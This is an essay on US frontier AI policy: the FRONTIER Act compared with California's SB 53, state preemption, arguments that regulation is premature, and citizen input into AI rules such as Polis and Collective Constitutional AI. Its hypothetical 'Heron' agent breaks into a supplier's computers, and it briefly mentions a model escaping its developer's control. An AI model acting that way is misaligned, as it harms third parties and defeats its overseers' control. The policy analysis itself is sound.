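OpenAI also proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before release, once it has the staff and expertise. CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from delays at the agency, but it also means Congress could undermine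 the evaluations by underfunding CAISI.

Two days after the blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to have safety frameworks, with liability of up to $1 million a day for violations. It would also have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. However, the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation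 bill* reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

The sponsors then turned the draft's frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The table compares SB 53 with the text of that version, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

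| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Content of safety frameworks | Topics set by statute, answers left to the company | Minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department |
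| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury | Reportable in every case |
| Audits | None required | Yearly audit of compliance, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle safety risks | No provision |
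| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| Timing | Enacted September 2025 | Frameworks and first audits due a year after enactment |

The federal bill improves on SB 53 by counting spending as well as revenue. A laboratory that has spent $2 billion but earned only $100 million would escape SB 53's heavier duties, but the federal bill would cover it. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, still expects the bill to reach only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

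The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed. Northgate, with $6 billion in revenue, would be in this group if it has also spent enough on AI. Its verifier would have access to its staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the department and Northgate at the same time, at least every six months. Northgate would then have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to do about any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the plan was adequate.

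The verifier would judge whether Heron's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. This is a strange test to give an auditor. Suppose Heron's expected benefits are worth $50 billion and it has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading Heron passes. Many people would still refuse that gamble, particularly those who would bear the loss without sharing in the benefits. Nobody can estimate the probability of such a disaster with any confidence, either.

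If the verifier concluded that Heron posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend Heron's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The FRONTIER Act therefore does more than require disclosure, though Northgate could still release Heron without first getting permission.

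The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government has already improvised such restrictions. In June 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, it effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's most powerful models and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own. Under the bill, the government would have had to give reasons for these actions, subject to court review.

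Congress has passed neither the draft nor the bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. A new Congress begins on January 3, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes, and any bill not passed by then lapses.

### Preemption

The Trump administration was trying to limit state AI laws well before the FRONTIER Act. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* describes a December 2025 executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered inconsistent with federal policy, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a uniform national standard, according to a Hoover Institution paper.

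The July version of the FRONTIER Act would restrict state AI laws more narrowly than the Great American AI Act draft, but with no end date, whereas the draft's freeze lasts three years. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. A court might still question whether "new" obligations include those in SB 53, which California passed in 2025.

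If the sponsors' reading is right, the bill has a serious gap. The bar on state laws would take effect immediately, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. For up to 12 months, California could not enforce its framework rules and the federal ones would not yet apply. According to the review by Hashim, Irwin and Ford, a revised FRONTIER Act had left stronger state laws in place by December, which would largely remove the problem.

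Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal framework has to be "a unifying, preemptive statute", because a patchwork of state rules has proved costly and confusing for other digital technologies. OpenAI adds that the most important risks are national or international in scope, but would still let states legislate on matters such as youth protection. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn what is now a minimum for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call.

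The burden of a patchwork of state laws looks small so far, since the laws are nearly identical and their heavier duties fall on companies that can afford lawyers. That could change if California adopts the baseline safety standards in its governor's November plan, which he presented as an example to the rest of the country (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). A developer might then have to build Heron differently to satisfy California, which would be a far bigger burden than filing similar paperwork in three states.

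Permanent preemption is especially hard to reconcile with "trust but verify", which relies on legislators revisiting the law once they have learned more. If states cannot strengthen their rules, only Congress can act on new evidence, and Congress has not yet passed even a first version of the law. Three years is a long time in AI, but a freeze that expires after three years does less damage than a permanent one.

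### Who writes the standards

The main objection to disclosure laws is that companies write the standards by which the state judges them. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented them from doing so.

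SB 53 may even reward vagueness. Suppose Northgate's framework promises to test Heron for sabotage every month, while a rival promises "appropriate testing". If both test twice a year, Northgate has broken the law and its rival probably hasn't. Northgate therefore has a reason to weaken its promise, which it can do as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days. Publicity may discourage that, but only if customers or journalists read the document.

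The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the objection, since the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks and a verifier would judge whether Northgate's precautions were adequate. However, the bill would not generally require Northgate to carry out the verifier's recommendations. Northgate could be fined for denying access or failing to respond, but if it responded and declined to fix a problem, the government's main remedy would be an emergency order, available only if catastrophe were imminent. The government-set standards in the SAFE draft would go further.

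Supporters of disclosure reply that regulators do not yet know which standards to write. OpenAI says that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but Senator Kelly, who does not, makes a similar admission about recognising dangerous models. In the meantime, published frameworks let officials compare several approaches already in use, and those drafting the next rule can learn from any that fail publicly.

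This is a good reason to let companies write the first draft of a dangerous-capability threshold, but a poor defence of SB 53's other gaps. Legislators did not need a mature science of AI safety to require a report when someone steals a frontier model's weights, or to let an auditor check whether a company follows its framework.

Regulators will also need people who can judge the frameworks, and such people are scarce. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. The first move gives the state some of the expertise it lacks. The other two are ordinary career choices, but they show how regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules meant to restrain it, could happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

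Supporters of disclosure can point out that California returned to SB 53 quickly, with Governor Gavin Newsom proposing to go beyond disclosure less than 14 months after the law's enactment. But the first public summary of incident reports under the law is not due until January 1, 2027. Although officials may have learned something from the confidential filings, the public case for stronger rules had to rest on other evidence, including incidents that companies disclosed though SB 53 did not require it.

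## The case that urgency is overstated or rules are premature

People can oppose new AI laws without thinking that AI is weak. The more careful opponents make one or more of four claims, often together: AI's effects will arrive slowly, existing law already covers most of the harms, rules written early lock in the wrong details, and restraint in one country lets another take the lead. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, told Congress in a short filing, *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025), that existing law would cover the harms, that new rules would be premature and that America could lose its lead to China. But the claims depend on different facts and are compatible with different laws.

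### Slow effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument against urgency in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. They distinguish between the invention of a method, the products built on it, and people's use of those products. Narayanan gives an example in slides for a World Bank conference. The invention is a language model, and the product is an AI code editor. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and much later people may come to expect software tailored to each of them.

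Each stage of adoption can only move so fast. A model that reads scans better than a radiologist changes little at a hospital until someone builds a product, a regulator clears it, doctors learn when to trust it and an insurer agrees to pay. A smarter model doesn't speed up most of those steps. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

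They also say in the guide that they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Their argument therefore doesn't depend on whether new models are breakthroughs or disappointments, which makes it much more robust than a list of things AI cannot do.

If AI's effects arrive slowly, governments have time to respond through ordinary lawmaking. Narayanan and Kapoor's general remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their examples in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) include screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing the computer security of schools, hospitals and power grids. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

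They oppose "extraordinary" interventions, meaning those that restrict activity before anyone has shown harm, burden toolmakers for what other people do with the tools, or bypass normal lawmaking. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. Their main target is attempts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading by controlling who may release a model. Limits on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, they argue, and models with public weights trail the best closed ones by only a few months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and would find it hard to avoid further restrictions.

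The best reply starts from the essay's own concession that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Slow adoption therefore doesn't protect against misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a separate argument about whether new tools help attackers or defenders more. Their evidence comes from software security. Automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them, yet defenders gained the most because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the transition was rough, with 15-year-olds knocking major shopping sites offline. Their evidence also covers only one field. A software company can send out a patch overnight, but nobody can do that for a population exposed to a new pathogen, so they want to block biological attacks earlier, when attackers try to buy materials and equipment.

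A bigger difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor is that developers use their own models. They hold that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, so society has many chances to intervene after development. Most of those chances disappear when the developer is also the first user. A hospital has many reasons to adopt a new model slowly, but a frontier developer can give one to its own engineers on the day it works. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own design, since it would still need real-world data, customers and permission. That may be true of curing diseases or running a bank, but it is less reassuring about a model that escapes its developer's control. They admit that "our whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

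Kapoor and Narayanan take that possibility more seriously in their later work with Rishi Bommasani, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). The three announce a research organisation, STABL, whose first agenda item is measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects.

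Kapoor and colleagues sort views on AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. They think many AI executives, and some of the industry's harshest critics, see the potential but dismiss the obstacles. Other people see the obstacles and want to keep them, for instance by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions so that society gets the benefits and can absorb the harms. If AI speeds up drug discovery and clinical trials become the bottleneck, they would ask how to make trials faster and more efficient.

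Kapoor and Narayanan reject panic but still see a need for governance. Their approach would require more of government than a licensing law would, because a licensing law binds a few companies, while resilience needs money and cooperation from thousands of hospitals, utilities and agencies. They concede that the United States is bad at this kind of work and has an underwhelming record on resilience so far. This weakens the case for patience, because the slow institutions that may delay AI's effects on ordinary work also delay defences against people who won't wait to misuse AI.

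### AI as a social technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi compare large models to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise relationships among people. They think it is a category error to treat the models as self-motivated agents in the making. Someone who asks a language model about a rash is drawing on thousands of people who once wrote about rashes, though it feels like a conversation with a machine. Someone buying coffee is similarly connected to growers they know only through a price.

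On this view, people can argue for oversight without predicting a takeover. Governments gave citizens the right to see their files and appeal official decisions without first deciding whether a bureaucracy had a mind. AI raises the same questions about who gains power over whom when a model comes between a teacher and a pupil, or a benefits office and a claimant, and what the weaker party can do about it. Farrell and Shalizi think that nobody can predict the consequences, but that researchers can map them as they happen. This counts against detailed rules based on forecasts and in favour of giving researchers the data they would need.

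The comparison fits AI agents less well, since a library doesn't break into a supplier's computers. It still holds for bureaucracies, which produce outcomes that nobody in them chose, but it doesn't settle who should have stopped the break-in. Farrell and Shalizi also describe model output as a loose approximation of human reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with models writing most of the code at the company that makes them. Their argument doesn't depend on that description, since a very capable technology can reorganise social relationships too.

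### The law that already exists

Existing laws already apply to AI companies. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025) lists consumer protection law, civil rights law, the power to recall products and remedies developed by courts, such as damages for negligence. A landlord who turns away tenants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a model screened the applicants. Thierer also quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which stated in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, discrimination and data security laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context".

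Thierer concludes that governments should regulate what AI systems do, sector by sector, rather than their inputs. Howell (2026) makes a milder argument in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* She thinks managing risk in every industry that uses AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't be expected to do it alone. One good practical reason to agree is that a medicines regulator already knows which dosing errors kill people, while a new AI agency would have to learn this.

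Existing law works best when a harm has already happened to someone who can show who was at fault. In the Heron story, an agent broke into a supplier's computers without anyone intending it, and the main American computer-crime statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. The supplier could sue for negligence, but American courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses. The supplier would also have to prove what a careful developer would have done, in a field with little settled practice.

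Liability is weakest for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose Northgate is worth $50 billion and Heron has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, but Northgate could lose at most $50 billion in court, so its expected liability is only $500 million. If a $2 billion precaution would remove the danger, society would want Northgate to take it, but a company that cared only about lawsuits would not. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but would require a new law.

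None of this justifies a new statute for every familiar harm that AI can cause. A legislator who wants to ban discrimination by AI should first be able to say what existing civil rights law doesn't cover. The case for new law is much stronger when a developer uses a model internally, where there may be no customer, no victim, and nobody outside the developer who knows what happened.

### Rules written too early

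Thierer's broader philosophy is permissionless innovation, which R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* describes as the idea that society thrives when innovators don't need prior approval to create. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which requires them to first convince someone that a new thing is safe. According to the Mercatus Center, which published his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), he argues that a precautionary approach leads to fewer services, higher prices and slower growth.

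Legislators can only write rules for technology that already exists. Econlib's *Recent Reading* (2014), paraphrasing Thierer, gives the example of Uber and Lyft. By the time governments had written rules to accommodate them, those rules would almost certainly be wrong for whatever came next. Yet rules tend to stay, because large companies learn to comply and may come to value the burden on smaller rivals. Thierer quotes a remark that "paperwork favors the powerful". This is the Collingridge dilemma applied to the law itself: early on, legislators don't know what to write, and by the time they do, the existing rule has supporters who want to keep it.

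Thierer's favourite example is nuclear power. He says in the interview that Americans have "precautionary-principled" it out of existence. He also blames regulation for Europe's weak digital sector, though Europe and America differ in many other ways, including how easily a startup can raise money. The EU's compute threshold for AI is already a better example for his case, because newer ways of improving models have partly undermined it.

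In 2025, Thierer proposed a "learning period" in which Congress would block certain new AI rules at the federal, state and local levels for a limited time, while older laws continued to apply. New kinds of AI would have room to develop, and officials could find out which problems needed attention. He cites as precedents a 1998 law against discriminatory internet taxes and a 2004 law that kept regulators from hampering commercial human spaceflight.

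Those precedents also weaken his argument. Congress made the first permanent in 2016, and the second does not expire until 2028, 24 years after it passed. A ban on rules can gain defenders just as a rule can. Legislators can also correct an early mistake before it does much damage. Thierer himself says Colorado voted to delay its AI law because of the law's costs and confusing provisions. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that Senator Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill in 1995 that would have criminalised any online description of how to make a bomb. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

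A more serious problem is that officials may not learn much during a learning period. Developers hold most of the relevant evidence, so if Congress also blocks rules that would make them share it, officials could end the period knowing little more than what companies had chosen to publish. Waiting doesn't guarantee developers freedom either, because officials with broad powers can still act against a developer that has no statute to comply with. After the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected to "this escalation of government intervention", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026).

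In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it less clear how much this will speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. They still think the uncertainty justifies some preparation, and recommend measures that legislators would be glad of if the danger proved real and could live with if it didn't. Training government evaluators fits that description, unlike a permanent cap on model size.

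### Whether law has to keep up at all

A law has to match the technology it governs only if its terms depend on technical details. Thierer worries that law moves too fast, and people who cite the pacing problem worry that it moves too slowly, but both assume that any law has to match its technology. Since 1938, American law has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress did not have to foresee television or chatbots, because the ban concerns how a business treats people. The Delaney Clause worked less well over time because it tied a ban on food additives to one kind of laboratory finding.

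Frontier AI laws contain some provisions that should last and others that may soon become outdated. A duty to report the theft of a model's weights would remain useful after almost any change in how developers train models, as would a ban on punishing employees who report a danger. A threshold of 10^26 operations, however, may be outdated by the end of the decade. Legislators can therefore put the lasting duties in the statute and let an agency revise the numbers, which answers much of the objection that any early rule will lock in the wrong details.

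Someone still has to decide what broad duties require, though. "Reasonable care" in training a frontier model means little until a regulator or a court has applied it to some cases, and courts can take years. Georgetown Law (2025) finds that regulators already struggle to translate aims such as "avoid deceiving consumers" into forms that work inside digital systems, and that their results are sometimes outdated and hard to revisit. It proposes redesigning the regulatory system to be more nimble. Speed therefore still matters, but mostly for the people who apply the law, since the statute itself can be old.

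### Competition with China

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026) that slowing innovation "will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century". He was answering Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres. Thierer makes the same case from the right. The strongest form of the argument is that even a sensible safety rule protects people only from the models it covers. If the rule slows American developers enough for Chinese ones to pass them, much of the world may end up using models from companies that never had to follow it, and an authoritarian government may gain a military advantage.

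China has AI rules, though the argument often treats it as a country without them. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people. Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Chinese developers made rapid progress under the 2023 rules, so official checks before a public launch evidently don't prevent a country from competing. In April 2025 Thierer told a House subcommittee that he was "stunned" at how fast China had caught up (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “DeepSeek*, 2025).

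Still, China's rules are a poor model of safety regulation. They require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and they exempt systems that developers have not offered to the public. An American limit on the internal use of frontier models would restrict something that China's rules do not cover.

China also restricts exports of AI technology. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation technology, among other things, to its export-control catalogue. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, would then have needed the government's permission to sell TikTok's recommendation algorithm to an American buyer. The commerce ministry's stated aims included safeguarding national economic security. The revision shows that Beijing will restrain its own companies when it sees a national interest in doing so, but not that it would slow development, since a country competing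 on AI might also keep valuable technology at home.

It is also somewhat unclear what the two countries are racing for. RAND describes five contests: developing artificial general intelligence, using AI in the military, adopting it across the economy, dominating the global market and managing its large-scale risks. A country could lead in the first and do badly in the last. Delay would matter most if a small lead in capability were decisive. Anyone who thinks AI's effects will take decades to arrive should doubt that it is, because a country would then gain more from using AI well than from having a better model a few months early. The two objections are therefore in tension, and a politician who makes both should explain how they fit together.

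AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that persistent uncertainty about AI makes pursuing dominance risky and should push rivals towards cooperation. But uncertainty could as easily frighten them into racing, since a government that can't tell how far ahead its rival is may prefer to assume the worst and speed up.

### Which laws the objections leave room for

| Objection | Disclosure laws | Binding controls |
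|---|---|---|
| Effects arrive slowly | Compatible; more evidence helps society adapt | Weighs against licensing models, much less against rules for particular uses |
| Existing law already applies | Compatible where courts and regulators lack information | Conflicts with controls that duplicate old law, but not with ones that fill a gap |
| Early rules fix the wrong details | Compatible if the duties are broad and easy to revise | Conflicts with pre-release approval and fixed technical limits |
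| Restraint hands the lead to a rival | Compatible, since paperwork costs little time | Conflicts in proportion to the delay, unless the rival accepts similar limits |

A full moratorium on new AI rules would exclude both kinds of law, but few people in this debate insist on one. In September 2025, five months after his filing on the learning period, Thierer told Congress it could consider new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules, and could give CAISI more authority and money to oversee frontier models. He wanted federal rules to preempt state frontier laws, so he would object to SB 53 more because it is a state law than because it requires disclosure. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, also accepts "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns", and expects the president to veto a stricter bill.

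Narayanan and Kapoor go much further, though Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, notes that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. The two groups disagree strongly about the coming decades, but they agree that governments should require frontier developers to be transparent about their safety measures, that whistleblowers need stronger protection, and that a secret burst of rapid AI improvement would be dangerous.

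The two researchers best known for calling AI a normal technology also agree that independent auditors should regularly evaluate AI systems, both during and at the end of training. That would be closer scrutiny than under California's SB 53, which requires no audit at any stage.

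## Giving citizens a direct say, and what has come of it

Engineers and auditors can estimate how likely an AI model is to cause harm, but they have no special authority on how much harm people should accept, or in return for what. That is a value judgment, and advocates of giving citizens a direct say argue that neither companies nor experts have the right to make it alone.

The risk a verifier might have to judge under the FRONTIER Act is one example. Even if experts agreed on the chance of a disaster, someone would still have to decide whether to accept it, and a nurse who would share the danger has as much right to an opinion on that as the engineer who built the model. The same applies to decisions about how AI is used, such as whether schools should use it to help teachers or to replace them.

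In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI for society's benefit. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who helps design citizens' assemblies, accepts their warning in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, but objects that society appears in the statement only as a beneficiary.

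*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) makes another argument, based on fairness, that draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel. He thinks AI developers should look for principles that are "widely held to be fair" rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it in. People who dislike a rule may still accept it if everyone had an equal chance to argue and vote.

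These are good arguments against leaving the choice to companies, but they don't establish the need for a new institution, because elected legislators routinely make value judgments. Supporters of a direct say can reply that an election bundles AI with taxes, schools and everything else, so the result is little guide to what voters want from AI. A national legislature also answers only to its own voters, while the models affect people everywhere. However, voters can remove a legislator but not a panel chosen by lot.

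### Polls and deliberation

In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) wrote in October that popular demand for AI regulation had surged in recent months, and cited a June report from Johns Hopkins University that Americans strongly support it. But he considers it an open question what sort of regulation they want and from whom, and thinks polls can give only "broad indicators".

Someone who tells a pollster that the government should regulate AI might want a disclosure law, pre-release approval or a ban on a local data centre, and may never have heard of the first two. Wording also matters a great deal. More people will probably agree that the government should check AI models for safety than that it should be able to delay a useful medical model for six months, though both describe pre-release approval. Frazier also links to a poll in which Americans wanted independent expertise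 as a guardrail. Its publisher, Fathom, promotes independent verification, so readers should check how the questions were worded before relying on the percentages.

Deliberation is supposed to fix this by giving people time and information before they answer. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes a citizens' assembly that Snohomish County, Washington, held in 2026 on how its government should use AI. Forty randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Together they put in over 1,000 hours, or at least 25 hours each. Few people can spare that much time, which is why assemblies stay small.

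A deliberative poll is quicker. Organisers ask a random sample of people some questions, let them discuss the subject in small groups, and then ask the same questions again. On March 23, 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry held one with two universities on using AI against false information and deepfakes, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says in a talk on archive.tw that the ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 people who statistically resembled the population. Participants met online in groups of ten, and an idea went forward only if its author could persuade the other nine.

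The participants did better on factual questions afterwards, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation. About 85% supported stronger self-regulation by large platforms. According to the ministry's figures, quoted in Japanese notes on the assembly, support for substantial fines fell 4.4 percentage points after the discussion, to 85.5%, and support for making platforms mainly responsible fell 3.2 points, to 85.3%.

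Opinions barely moved, so an ordinary poll of the same people would have given nearly the same answers on these questions. But officials did learn that support for fines holds up after people discuss the arguments against them. Most participants evidently wanted both self-regulation and fines, and officials can't tell from the percentages which one participants would give up if they could have only one.

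Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs promised only that the participants' views would provide "important references" for policy. It then presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. In July 2024, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires online platforms to verify who is paying for an advert. The law is consistent with what the participants wanted, but Tang says the ministry convened them because fraudulent adverts were already a problem, so legislators had reason to act regardless of the participants' views.

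### How Polis measures agreement

Taiwan has a longer record with Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. In a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang credits vTaiwan, a process that uses Polis, with half a dozen laws and regulations, including rules for Uber.

Polis first sorts people into opinion groups. It places participants on a two-dimensional map so that those who vote alike are close together, and then divides the map into clusters. Each statement gets a group-consensus score, which estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree and multiplies the estimates together:

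$$\text{score} = \prod_{\text{groups}} \frac{\text{agrees} + 1}{\text{votes} + 2}$$

The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. If only two people in a group have voted and both agree, the estimate is 3/4 instead of 1.

Suppose there are two groups of 50 people, and everyone votes on each statement. One statement gets support from 48 people in the first group and 14 in the second, so its score is 49/52 × 15/52, or about 0.27. Another gets support from 30 people in each group, so its score is 31/52 × 31/52, or about 0.36. The second statement ranks higher even though it has fewer supporters overall (60, compared with 62). Because the score is a product, near-unanimity in one group can't make up for rejection by the other.

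*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees promise in training models on public input but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers this objection, because a bare majority can't push a statement to the top of the list if a whole opinion group dislikes it. But this protects only groups that the software detects. If 30 people in a sample of 1,000 share an unusual need, they probably won't form a cluster, and everyone else can outvote them. The score also favours statements that meet little objection, so the hardest questions tend to drop out.

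### A constitution written by the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to ask 1,002 American adults to write rules for a language model. Anthropic was already training Claude with a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible responses, and the public's rules would be an alternative to it. Huang and colleagues know of no earlier language model fine-tuned on rules written by the public.

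The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region, but the researchers could not match it on race using the survey company's tools. They also screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. The filter was understandable, but it excluded people whom AI may affect even if they have never taken an interest in it.

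The participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers had written 21 examples to start them off, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They then removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive statements, which left 275. They also ruled out "The AI should report illegal activity", reasoning that a constitution can't give a model the means to report anything. An agent with an email account now has the means, so whether it should report illegal activity, which seemed a technical question in 2023, is now a choice about values.

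The researchers kept the statements with the highest group-consensus scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each of the two opinion groups agree with it. They reworded each statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

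They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two documents shared about half of their concepts, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did equally well in maths and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution declined to answer.

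This is good evidence that ordinary people can competently write principles for a chatbot, but weaker evidence that they controlled the result. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to settle conflicts between principles. Almost everyone wants an AI model to be both helpful and harmless, but people disagree about what it should do when it can't be both.

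One of the public's ideas probably reached a product. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that Claude 3's constitution gained a principle on respect for disability rights, which resembles one the participants had endorsed. But the public did not write the next constitution, released in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says the document describes "Anthropic's vision for Claude's values and behavior". Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote it with help from Claude and a few outside experts. The document itself, *Claude's Constitution*, credits many people inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models, and calls itself the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude.

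Anthropic has since consulted far more people about a much looser question. According to Landemore, in 2025 its AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope to use it for. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page adds that the interviews covered their fears. Everyone in the sample already used Claude and chose to take part, so a few hundred randomly selected people would be a better guide to what the wider public thinks. The interviews also didn't ask anyone to approve or reject a rule.

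### OpenAI's search for disagreements

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) begins by conceding that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of five to 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI and explained their rankings. Participants did not read the Model Spec itself.

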